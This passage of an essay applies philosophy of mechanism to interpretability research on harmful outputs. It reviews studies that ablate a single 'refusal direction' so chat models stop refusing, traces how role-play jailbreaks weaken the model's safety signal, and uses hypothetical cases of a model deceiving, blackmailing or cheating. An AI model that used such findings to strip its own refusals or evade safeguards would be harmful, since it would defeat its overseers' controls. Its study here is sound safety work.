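Whichever kind of part researchers choose, they usually name each one after what it seems to represent, and these names can lead to mistakes. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a state inside the network and for the thing in the world that the state represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. For example, a direction in the activations is a vehicle, and its content might be the Golden Gate Bridge.

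Suppose an autoencoder has a feature that is most active on passages about lies, fraud and betrayal, and a researcher labels it "deception". The feature then becomes active while the model is answering a customer, and the researcher concludes that the model is deceiving the customer. This confuses what the feature represents with what the model is doing. The same feature could be active while the model summarises a fraud trial, writes a spy story or warns the customer about a scam. On the standard philosophical account that Williams and colleagues describe, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false. The feature's activity is not evidence that the customer believes something false or that the model intends them to.

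The opposite mistake is to treat an inactive "deception" feature as a sign of honesty. A model could mislead a customer without representing this as deception.

A feature's label may also misdescribe what the feature represents. For example, a feature labelled "harmful request" may only respond to alarming words. An investigator could check this by testing the feature on a harmless question that sounds violent, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and on a dangerous request in bland language.

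An investigator can correctly label what a state represents without knowing what role that content plays. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it alight, although both involve representing the same fact. In a blackmail run, a state that represents Johnson's wife finding out about the affair could be part of a prediction, a threat the model is planning, or a summary of the emails. The investigator needs an intervention to distinguish between these.

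## Testing whether a candidate part belongs to the mechanism

In 2007 Craver proposed a way of using interventions to decide whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability.

### Craver's test

Mutual manipulability is a two-way test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part must change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour must change the part. The part must also lie inside the system. A computer's steady power supply fails the test because it does not change when the computer's behaviour does. Craver used the test to rule out by-products. For example, blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a mental task, but they can still perform it when the rise is prevented, so the rise is not a component of the mechanism.

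Biologists apply the test with three kinds of experiment, and each has a counterpart for neural networks. The biological examples here use the roundworm that backs away from a tap on the head.

| Experiment on the worm | Experiment on a network | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Silence a neuron, tap the head and watch the worm | Ablate the candidate, run the prompt and measure the behaviour | The behaviour needs the candidate |
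| Stimulate the neuron without a tap | Steer or patch the candidate in the contrast case | Activating the candidate is enough to produce the behaviour |
| Tap the head and record from the neuron | Run the prompt and the contrast case and compare the candidate's activity | The candidate responds to whatever triggers the behaviour |

Researchers call the first a test of necessity and the second a test of sufficiency. Both terms are too strong, because a part can be "necessary" on one set of prompts but not on another, and a direction can be "sufficient" for a threat only when the rest of the network is in place to write the email.

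### Changing a whole without changing its parts

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that nobody can properly carry out the second half of Craver's test, changing the behaviour to see whether the part changes. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who held that to show X affects Y, an experimenter must change X without affecting Y by any other route. If every patient who takes a new pill also spends a day in bed, their recovery doesn't show that the pill works.

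A whole and its parts can't be separated in this way. The process that turns a prompt into a threat consists of the activations of heads and neurons, so anything that changes the process also changes some of those activations directly. The process also can't cause its own parts, just as, in the philosopher David Lewis's example, speaking a sentence does not cause speaking its first half.

Craver and colleagues answer the objection by changing what the experimenter intervenes on. The experimenter sets the input, such as the tap on the worm's head, then records both the neuron and the movement. The tap is a separate, earlier event, so it can cause the neuron to fire in the ordinary way. Their revised test, which they call matched interlevel experiments, asks for four results:

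- With the input present, blocking the part changes or prevents the output.
- Activating the part produces the output.
- When the input produces the output, the part is active.
- The part's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The last condition is needed because a part can have effects at extreme values that it never has normally. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes a certain neuron fire faster, and making that neuron fire extremely fast can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm can't. Steering a model can also produce effects that don't occur normally. Suppose a desperation direction has a strength between 2 and 4 in ordinary runs, and an investigator steers it to 40. If the model then cheats, the result is little evidence of what the direction does at 3.

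Passing the revised test is evidence that a part belongs to the mechanism. According to Craver and colleagues, a part belongs because it lies causally between the input and the output.

Critics reply that this gives up the distinction between being part of a behaviour and causing it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that tapping the worm changes only the input. The phenomenon is how the worm responds to taps, and changing that would require something like rewiring its brain. For a network, the equivalent would be changing the weights rather than the prompt. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues from classic experiments on nerve impulses that the revised test establishes only causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. Şerban thinks mechanistic explanation survives this, because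 its power comes from skilful study of complex causal structures and does not depend on a special relation between wholes and parts.

Baumgartner and Casini keep the special relation but define it differently. They define a behaviour's constituents as a minimal set of its parts such that no cause can change the behaviour without also changing a member of the set. An experimenter can only gradually build support for the claim that a set meets this definition, by trying many causes and finding no exception.

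### What the dispute changes for an experimenter

An interpretability researcher would run much the same experiments whoever is right, but the dispute affects what the researcher can conclude from them. Şerban's reading is enough for most purposes, because a developer who knows which states carry a prompt's influence to a harmful answer knows where to intervene.

A part that fails the revised test may still be a component, like the bicycle's bottom bracket. Craver and colleagues offer the test only as a sufficient condition, and they note that it can also miss a kidney. Either kidney can regulate the blood's concentration on its own, so removing one may have no measurable effect, even though both normally do the work. An investigator who ablates a part and finds no effect therefore can't rule that part out. Baumgartner and Casini consider this a serious weakness, because Craver originally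 aimed to separate components from everything else.

They also describe a case in which a part passes every test although no influence ever runs through it. The case has one candidate part, one other route from input to output, and three background conditions. For a network, the background conditions could be three kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | When the candidate is active | What the output needs | Test that the candidate passes |
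|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always | The candidate and the other route | Blocking it stops the output |
| Second | Never, unless someone activates it | The candidate | Activating it produces the output |
| Third | Only when the input is present | The other route | It is active when the input produces the output |

A candidate part may respond to the input on some prompts and affect the output on others, but never do both on the same prompt. An investigator who ablated it on one set of prompts, steered it on a second and recorded it on a third could wrongly conclude that it belongs to the mechanism.

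Using the same prompts throughout is a good start. Baumgartner and Casini also recommend holding the other route fixed while changing the input and checking whether the output still changes. Activation patching comes close to doing this in a single step. If an investigator copies only the candidate's activity from the harmful run into its contrast case, the other route doesn't change. In this example, the patch would correctly show no effect on any of the three kinds of prompt.

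### When two parts can do the same job

Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, each promote a harmful answer, and that the harmful-answer score is the larger of their two contributions:

$$M = \max(A, B)$$

Ablating a head sets its contribution to 0. In one network, heads A and B each contribute 3 whenever the harmful prompt appears. In another, B contributes nothing while A is working and 3 when A is ablated.

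| Heads removed | First network: A, B | Score | Second network: A, B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| A | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| B | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone from the first network leaves the score unchanged, so an investigator who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though together they account for the whole score. A sufficiency test can detect each head. If both contribute 0 in the contrast case, copying A's activity from the harmful run raises the score from 0 to 3, and so does copying B's. Patching one head in the opposite direction, from the contrast case into the harmful run, misses its effect just as ablation does, because the unpatched head keeps the score at 3.

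The second network's scores are identical, so no combination of ablations can distinguish the two networks by score, but recording the heads' activity can. In the first network, both heads are active when the model gives the harmful answer, so both belong in the explanation. In the second, B was inactive during the original run, so it is not part of the mechanism that produced that answer. A developer who wants to prevent the answer still needs to know about B, because it will take over if the developer disables only A.

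### Self-repair in language models

Language models behave somewhat like the second network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect after removing single attention heads, across several models and on ordinary text. The repair was noisy and incomplete, and the amount varied from head to head.

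The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, are largely responsible for producing the right name. The model's score on this task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this score by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

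Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part to any method that examines parts one at a time in the intact network. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a part grows once the main parts are gone. For B in the second network, a simplified version of their measure gives

$$\text{growth} = \underbrace{(3 - 0)}_{\text{effect of removing B without A}} - \underbrace{(3 - 3)}_{\text{effect of removing B with A}} = 3$$

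For a head that has nothing to do with the answer, both effects and the growth are 0. The full method compares changes to all the output probabilities rather than to one chosen score, so researchers can use it without knowing the right answer in advance.

On GPT-2 small, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. To check whether any serious disruption would expose the same heads, the researchers also removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage. The figure then fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. They also removed the name movers while holding the heads they had found at their original activity. The score dropped sharply, which shows that changes in those heads had been compensating for the removal.

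An investigator still has to choose the main parts before using this method. If removing head A increases a second head's effect, that increase doesn't reveal a third head that becomes active only after both are removed.

### Backups or counterweights

When removing one part of a network seems to make another start compensating, the second part may instead have been opposing the first all along. Suppose the score is $A + B$, where $B = -A/2$. With $A = 4$, B is −2 and the score is 2. Removing A lowers the score to 0, not to −2 as A's contribution of 4 would suggest, because B also becomes 0. B seems to have compensated for half of the loss, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

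*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this explains self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

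As the signal weakens, a backup should do nothing at first and then switch on at some point, whereas a standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 changed steadily with the signal, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays that passed it on. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal levels predicted the responses at two levels in between, with a median error of 9% of the range. Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line, but a sudden switch would not.

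They had chosen directions whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. Their claim also covers GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test in the "Mary and John" circuit were counterweights. Gong and colleagues instead describe the backups in that circuit as dormant. A counterweight is active in the original run and holds the behaviour back, so an explanation should count it as part of the mechanism, but should leave out a dormant backup. Weakening a part gradually can show which description is right in a given case, which ablating it completely can't do.

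### Ablations that break the model

A part may have no special connection to harm even if ablating it stops a harmful answer. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 2 7B for the circuit that makes it answer jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is". They selected 5% of about 1.6 million connections between parts of the model, or roughly 80,000. When they removed these connections, the model no longer complied, but its full answers were nonsense.

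They therefore used the damaged model to write only the first token and let the original model continue. On one set of jailbreaks, the refusal rate was 80%, compared with 30% when the answer started with a random token. This suggests that almost any disturbance to the opening causes some refusals, but damaging the selected connections caused more. On a set about hacking and theft, the rates were closer, at 48% and 28%.

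The comparison with a random token makes this result much more informative than the 80% figure alone, but the result still doesn't show that the circuit is specific to jailbreaks. The damaged model often repeated the same token and nearly always produced the same output, which suggests that the researchers had removed connections it needs for writing in general. They did not test how the removal affected ordinary tasks. Removing an equally large random set of connections would have been another useful comparison.

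### Internal states that never occur naturally

Setting an activation to zero may seem to remove its signal, but zero is not always neutral. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 when a statement is true and 6 when it is false. The difference of 2 carries the information, and the neutral value is 7. Setting the neuron to zero moves it from 8 by four times the natural difference, towards "false" and far beyond it. Ahmad and colleagues make this point with a scale, $\lambda$, on which an activation $v$ has the value

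$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is the activation on its opposite, and $m$ is the midpoint between them. The original activation is at $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint at 0 and the opposite at −1. In the example, an activation of zero is at −7. The same ablation changes different activations by different amounts, so averaging the results across prompts can mix a small intervention with a very large one.

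An average can be unnatural too. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 10 on the rest, its average of 5 is a value it never takes. Activation patching avoids this problem for the patched part, since its new value comes from a real run. But the rest of the network is still processing a different prompt, so the combination of activations may be one that no prompt produces.

The matching condition of Craver and colleagues helps guard against such results. Before trusting an intervention, an investigator can record the range of the candidate part's activity over many ordinary prompts and check that the value set by the intervention falls within that range.

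### Patching through a dormant path

Checking the range is not always enough. Makelov and colleagues warn that patching along a single direction can change the output through a path that is inactive in ordinary runs.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(x, y)$. $x$ is 2 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, but no later part of the network uses it. Later parts use only $y$, which is 0 for both requests. The activation therefore contributes nothing to the difference between the two answers.

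An investigator now tests the direction halfway between the two axes, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. It passes the recording test, because the harmful activation, $(2, 0)$, has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ along it and the harmless one has a strength of 0. To patch the direction, the investigator gives the harmless activation the same strength:

$$(0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$$

The patch raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The direction now seems to carry information about harm that the network uses, but it only combines information the network ignores with a path it wasn't using. The strength of $\sqrt{2}$ is natural, but the complete state, $(1, 1)$, is not.

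Patching the whole activation exposes the error, because it changes $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$, leaves $y$ at 0 and has no effect on the output. When copying part of a state has a larger effect than copying all of it, an investigator should suspect a dormant path. The same result can also occur without one, if something else in the whole state cancels the part's effect.

### Refusal and the single direction

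Researchers have tested refusal this way more than any other safety-related behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream that passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

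The direction also passed a recording test, which the researchers reported for only one small model. It was strongly present for harmful requests and much weaker for harmless ones. Removing the direction mostly left scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics within the normal range, so the models could still write without it, whereas Llama 2 needed its jailbreak circuit to write at all. Scores on a test of truthfulness did fall, perhaps because some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes.

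These results are good evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues wrote that it might stand for harm or danger, or for nothing that can be described simply. The tests also don't show that there is only one such direction, because finding one doesn't rule out others.

### Many directions

Later, in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of other directions, each of which could control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages.

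*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal. Models refuse requests for help with crimes, but also requests that lack essential information, ask for something beyond their abilities or treat them as human. The researchers found a direction for each category. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean that they were the same, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

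Adding the directions nevertheless had similar effects. On a test set where Gemma 2 9B normally refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, every direction raised both rates to 92–100%. The main exception in the other two models was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals to only 65–70% in Llama 3 8B and had almost no effect in Qwen 7B.

A sufficiency test can't distinguish between directions when the model refuses nearly everything. The wording of the refusals distinguished them better. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced statements about not being a person, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation using sparse autoencoders and found a core set of features (internal states) that many kinds of refusal share, and others specific to a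 topic or style.

The necessity test separated the categories better. Without the direction for safety refusals, models still refused about 30–50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. So whether a direction is necessary for "refusal" depends on which refusals the investigator chose as the target behaviour.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction of one small model down into features. Most of them concern manner (hedging, official language, politeness and apology). Only one feature carried the direction's causal effect, and it produces the word that opens the refusal. The others accompany refusal without causing it. An investigator who labelled the whole direction "harm" would be wrong about what it represents and about which part of it causes refusal.

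Joad and colleagues mention that Prakash and colleagues found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. If such self-repair is common, ablating features one at a time will understate how much refusal depends on each one.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm separately from refusal. They located the harmfulness direction at the request and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. *Minionese* reports that they also confirmed this separation with interventions.

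Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, traced this separation in prompts that ask a model to play a role. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how different the model's internal states were for the two. A value of 1 means that the difference was as strong, in the same direction, as it was without the role-play. In the later layers of three models, the results were:

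| Where the researchers measured | Refusal failed | Refusal held |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | Not compared here |
| Where the answer begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

With role-play, the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while reading them, but much less of this distinction remained when they began to answer. More of it remained when they refused. These measurements only show an association, so the researchers also shifted the internal states at the start of the answer back towards their values without role-play. This restored refusal, in some settings on every request. However, the researchers had chosen those settings using the same requests, so the perfect score is weaker evidence.

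Related interventions still worked on requests the researchers had set aside, but they were not selective. One raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. A state that makes a model refuse almost anything may influence refusal without carrying information about harm.

Patching single parts of Llama gave more precise results. Replacing the output of three attention heads with their output from a prompt without the role-play scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points, while doing the same to random groups of heads did not have this effect. This is strong evidence that the three heads matter in that model for that kind of prompt.

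Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether an influential MLP works through a different group of heads two layers later. Replacing the MLP's output alone reduced harmful answers by 40.6 points, replacing the heads' output alone reduced them by 34.4, and replacing both reduced them by 53.1. If the MLP worked through those heads, holding them at their original output should have weakened its effect, but the effect did not change. Both parts influence whether the model refuses, but the experiment found no sign that the MLP does so through the heads. Showing that recognition and refusal are separate functions would require a double dissociation, in which researchers disrupt each function while leaving the other intact.

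## Finding out whether the network separates into modules

Patching showed that three attention heads in Llama influence refusal. To say what those heads contribute, an investigator has to assume that they perform a distinct function that the rest of the network mostly does not. Training does not guarantee this, because it optimizes the network's outputs regardless of how the work is divided internally.

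### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a kind of system that people can understand one part at a time. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ widely. After a few days, the temperature will be almost uniform throughout the building.

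Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ per degree of temperature difference. These rates are large within a room, but between rooms they are all below a small number $\varepsilon$. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

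Simon thought that complex systems without this structure might "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would exceed people's capacity for memory and calculation. He also treated the property as a matter of degree, since fewer systems qualify when $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

Simon used an example of two watchmakers to explain why he expected near-decomposability in living things. Each builds watches from 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever they add a part, and unfinished work falls apart when they are interrupted. One builds the whole watch in a single sequence, while the other first makes stable groups of ten. The first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long. Evolution should favour stable sub-units for the same reason.

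This argument gives much less reason to expect modules in a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights together, and the network can still work if two jobs share the same neurons. A transformer's layers aren't isolated from each other either, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream. Simon met a similar difficulty in economics, where consumption has strong links to most industries, and he loosened his definition to allow for it.

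Weak links can also matter more than they seem. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that the 1962 account leaves out causal non-linearity, which lets small differences grow into large ones. Every layer of a transformer includes non-linear steps, so an investigator can't dismiss an interaction between two parts just because the signal between them is small.

### Decomposition and localisation

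In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied how life scientists find mechanisms. They describe decomposition as trying to distinguish a system's functions and its structural parts, and localisation as attributing particular functions to particular structures. For example, a biologist localises a function by saying that mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP. Both strategies can fail because they rely on nature being largely decomposable, which it sometimes isn't.

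In Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition*, a model is mechanistic if it identifies a system's components and assigns them specific tasks. But the last part of *Discovering Complexity* deals with densely connected systems where this method fails, including the early neural networks that psychologists used to model thinking. Bechtel and Richardson call these systems emergent mechanisms and still allow for mechanistic explanations of them without functional decomposition or localisation.

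Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, but that some explanations in neuroscience violate both. They conclude that philosophers must either broaden the definition or accept that some explanations in biology are not mechanistic. A follow-up chapter with the same title, marked "2.0", attributes the failures of decomposition and localisation to contextuality, roughly the dependence of a part's role on its surroundings, and to constraints that act on the system as a whole.

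Under the definition used here for networks, a mechanism has parts, activities and organisation, so an emergent mechanism can qualify. But it would still be a mistake to label its parts one by one, as "the harm detector" or "the refusal head".

### Signs that a network does not separate

Several results can warn an investigator that a network doesn't divide along the lines they have drawn:

- Any ablation large enough to stop the behaviour also damages unrelated abilities, as when Llama 2 lost its ability to write sensibly along with its compliance.
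- A label that fits a part on one set of prompts fails on another.
- The list of parts keeps growing as the investigator asks for a closer match to the network's behaviour.
- The effects of separate ablations don't add up to the effect of a joint one.

The last of these is easy to measure. If $E(A)$ is the effect of ablating part A on the behaviour, the interaction between A and B is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

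$I$ is zero when the two parts contribute independently. When either of two heads can keep a harmful-answer score at 3 by itself, ablating one leaves the score unchanged and ablating both lowers it by 3, so $I$ is 3. An investigator can handle a few such pairs, but 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If most of these interact strongly, the investigator faces the kind of calculation Simon thought was beyond people.

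All four signs can also appear in a network that does separate, if the investigator has picked the wrong parts.

### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists look for separate functions by studying damage. If an injury to one region of the brain impairs a person's speech but not their recognition of faces, the two abilities may use different mechanisms, or speech may be more fragile. An injury elsewhere that impairs face recognition but not speech rules out the explanation that speech is more fragile. The two results together are called a double dissociation.

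Showing that a model has separate modules for recognizing harm and for refusing would require two interventions. One would stop the model from telling harmful requests from harmless ones but leave it able to refuse when instructed to, for example when told to turn down all questions about cooking. The other would stop it from refusing but leave it able to say correctly which requests are harmful.

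A module, in this sense, is a component or group of components whose job an investigator can disrupt while leaving other jobs intact. It need not be a set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity, each less strict than the one before. The differences are easiest to see in a layer with two neurons that carries a signal $a$ for one task and a signal $b$ for another:

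| Level | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | How to separate the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | $a$ | $b$ | They are already separate |
| Separate after a rotation | $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | Rotate the axes by 45 degrees |
| Separate after a linear map | $a+b$ | $b$ | Subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 |

In the middle row, silencing either neuron corrupts both signals, so someone who ablated single neurons would conclude that the tasks are inseparable. After a rotation, each signal lies on its own axis. In the bottom row, the directions of the two signals are not at right angles, so no rotation separates them perfectly, but the subtraction does.

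Saha and colleagues apply the same idea to whole layers. They multiply a layer's activation $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}]$$

Two of the blocks are each meant for one task, and the third, the residual, holds everything else. At the strictest level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons. At the next, it may rotate the space. At the loosest, it may be any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least, stays within a limit. Without this limit, $Q$ could separate two almost identical directions by magnifying tiny differences between them.

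To test the result, they set one task's block to zero, convert back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network carry on. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the drops in accuracy on the tasks they meant to disrupt, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the drops on the tasks they meant to spare. Their double dissociation index is

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\ 0\big)$$

The index uses the weaker of the two intended effects and the worse of the two side effects, so one successful ablation can't make up for an unselective one.

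### Results from recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues ran these ablations on recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each moment in time. All the networks had 256 units. In one task, the network received noisy evidence about motion and about colour, and a signal told it which of the two to judge. No reordering or rotation separated the two judgements, but a linear map did. The table gives average accuracy over ten networks:

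| Intervention | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Remove the motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Remove the colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remove the residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. Although the measure can approach 1, it could hardly exceed 0.37 here, because each judgement has only two possible answers and a network reduced to guessing would still score 50%.

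The last row shows that the separation is only partial. Removing the residual harms both judgements about equally, so each judgement depends on something outside its own block.

The other experiments used networks that had each learned 11 tasks. Yang and colleagues had previously found clusters of specialised units in such networks when the units used the softplus function, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones. They found no clusters when the units used tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

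| How they divided the network | Index with tanh | Index with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| After a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

For tanh, even searching for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. The tanh network partly separates the two tasks, but not into separate neurons. For softplus, the small fall from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from the search for a good map or from chance in the test, rather than from the network, because every rotation is also a permitted linear map.

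If a method like this is flexible enough, it might detect modules that aren't there. Saha and colleagues checked for this in the networks that judged motion and colour. Random maps that stretched the space as much as the learned ones gave an index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010.

The method also fails on tasks that share computations. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to make the same comparison with a delay, the best index from any linear map was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. The index was about the same when the second task added a cue indicating which stimuli to attend to.

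These failures matter more for harmful outputs than the successes do. Writing a threat and writing a polite request both involve working out who the reader is, what they want and how to phrase an email. The two therefore probably share most of their machinery, as the two versions of the comparison, with and without a delay, did. The network is unlikely to have a module for blackmail as a whole, though a smaller step, such as choosing a threat over a request, might still have its own.

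### Information that can be read separately

Saha and colleagues also studied pretrained vision and language models, and write in their abstract that content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation". In these models, however, they tested the blocks by retrieval, finding the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within one block and checking what those neighbours had in common with it. They say a natural next step is to ablate and then test behaviour.

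For Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the original image's artistic style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When the researchers could only reorder neurons, both ratios were close to 1, which means no separation. Most other vision models showed a similar pattern, but ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, showed little separation of style under any map.

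In GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, researchers tried to separate a sentence's grammatical form and its meaning into two blocks. They scored each block by how much better it was than the other at finding sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning, from 0 for no advantage to 1 if the other block never succeeded. Both scores were 0 with reordered neurons, but a linear map gave 0.95 for grammar and 0.79 for meaning. The meaning score is less impressive than it looks, because paraphrases often share words.

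Retrieval shows that someone can read two kinds of information separately, but not that the model uses them separately. In the networks that judged motion and colour, a single direction for each judgement accounted for about 77% of the variation in the strength of the evidence, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Separating the judgements took blocks of around 15 dimensions. An investigator who finds a single direction that predicts "threat" well in a language model may likewise have found only a small part of what the model relies on.

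### A test at the decision boundary

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) define separability for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They ask whether a trained classifier divides into one smaller network per class without changing its decisions.

They focus mainly on inputs near the decision boundary, where a slight change would switch the predicted class. Two networks can have the same average accuracy and still disagree there. A model that either refuses or complies has a similar boundary, and many jailbreaks work by moving a request just across it. A decomposition that is right on average but wrong near the boundary would therefore fail on the cases that an investigator of harmful outputs cares about.

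Nobody can compute the exact boundary of a large network, so Lee and colleagues use the margin between the two highest class scores:

$$m(x) = z_{\text{top}}(x) - z_{\text{second}}(x)$$

They treat the 20% of test inputs with the smallest margins as the boundary region. For each class they then learn which units of the original network to keep, without changing any weights, and combine the resulting smaller networks into a new classifier. If $S_i$ is the set of units kept for class $i$, and $S$ the full set, the decomposition has to meet three conditions:

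- The new classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10% of the boundary inputs.
- No two components overlap too much: $|S_i \cap S_j| \,/\, |S_i \cup S_j| \le 0.5$.
- Every component leaves out at least 30% of the original units: $|S_i| \,/\, |S| \le 0.7$.

The limit on disagreement would be easy to meet without the limit on overlap. A standard pruning method, Wanda, produced components that changed fewer than 1% of decisions near the boundary, but it had in effect used the same subnetwork for every class, since any two components could overlap by as much as 99.4%.

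The method passed in only one setting. A small version of the language model BERT, trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, disagreed with the original on 5.2% of boundary inputs, or at most 6.4% allowing for sampling error. The largest overlap was 0.36. The same kind of model failed when it sorted news stories into four topics, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, also failed. For both, there was a trade-off between agreeing with the original and keeping the overlap low.

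Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are much easier to decompose than vision models. Their evidence from language tasks is weak, with one pass and one failure, and they partly acknowledge this when they say that success depends on the task. In the task that passed, each component keeps half of the units, and two halves chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.33. The largest overlap of 0.36 therefore shows that the components are not copies of one another, but it hardly shows that each class has its own machinery. The conditions for passing also do not require that damage to one component leave the other classes intact, as a test for double dissociation would.

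The failures are inconclusive for a different reason. The method keeps or removes whole neurons and channels, so it tests for modules only at the strictest of Saha and colleagues' three levels. A vision transformer could fail this test and still represent its classes in separate subspaces that don't line up with individual neurons.

### Many routes to the same behaviour

Philosophers of mind call a state such as pain multiply realisable if different physical processes can produce it, for example in a human and an octopus. Sceptics about mechanistic interpretability argue that, similarly, many different patterns of activation inside a single network can lead to the same harmful answer.

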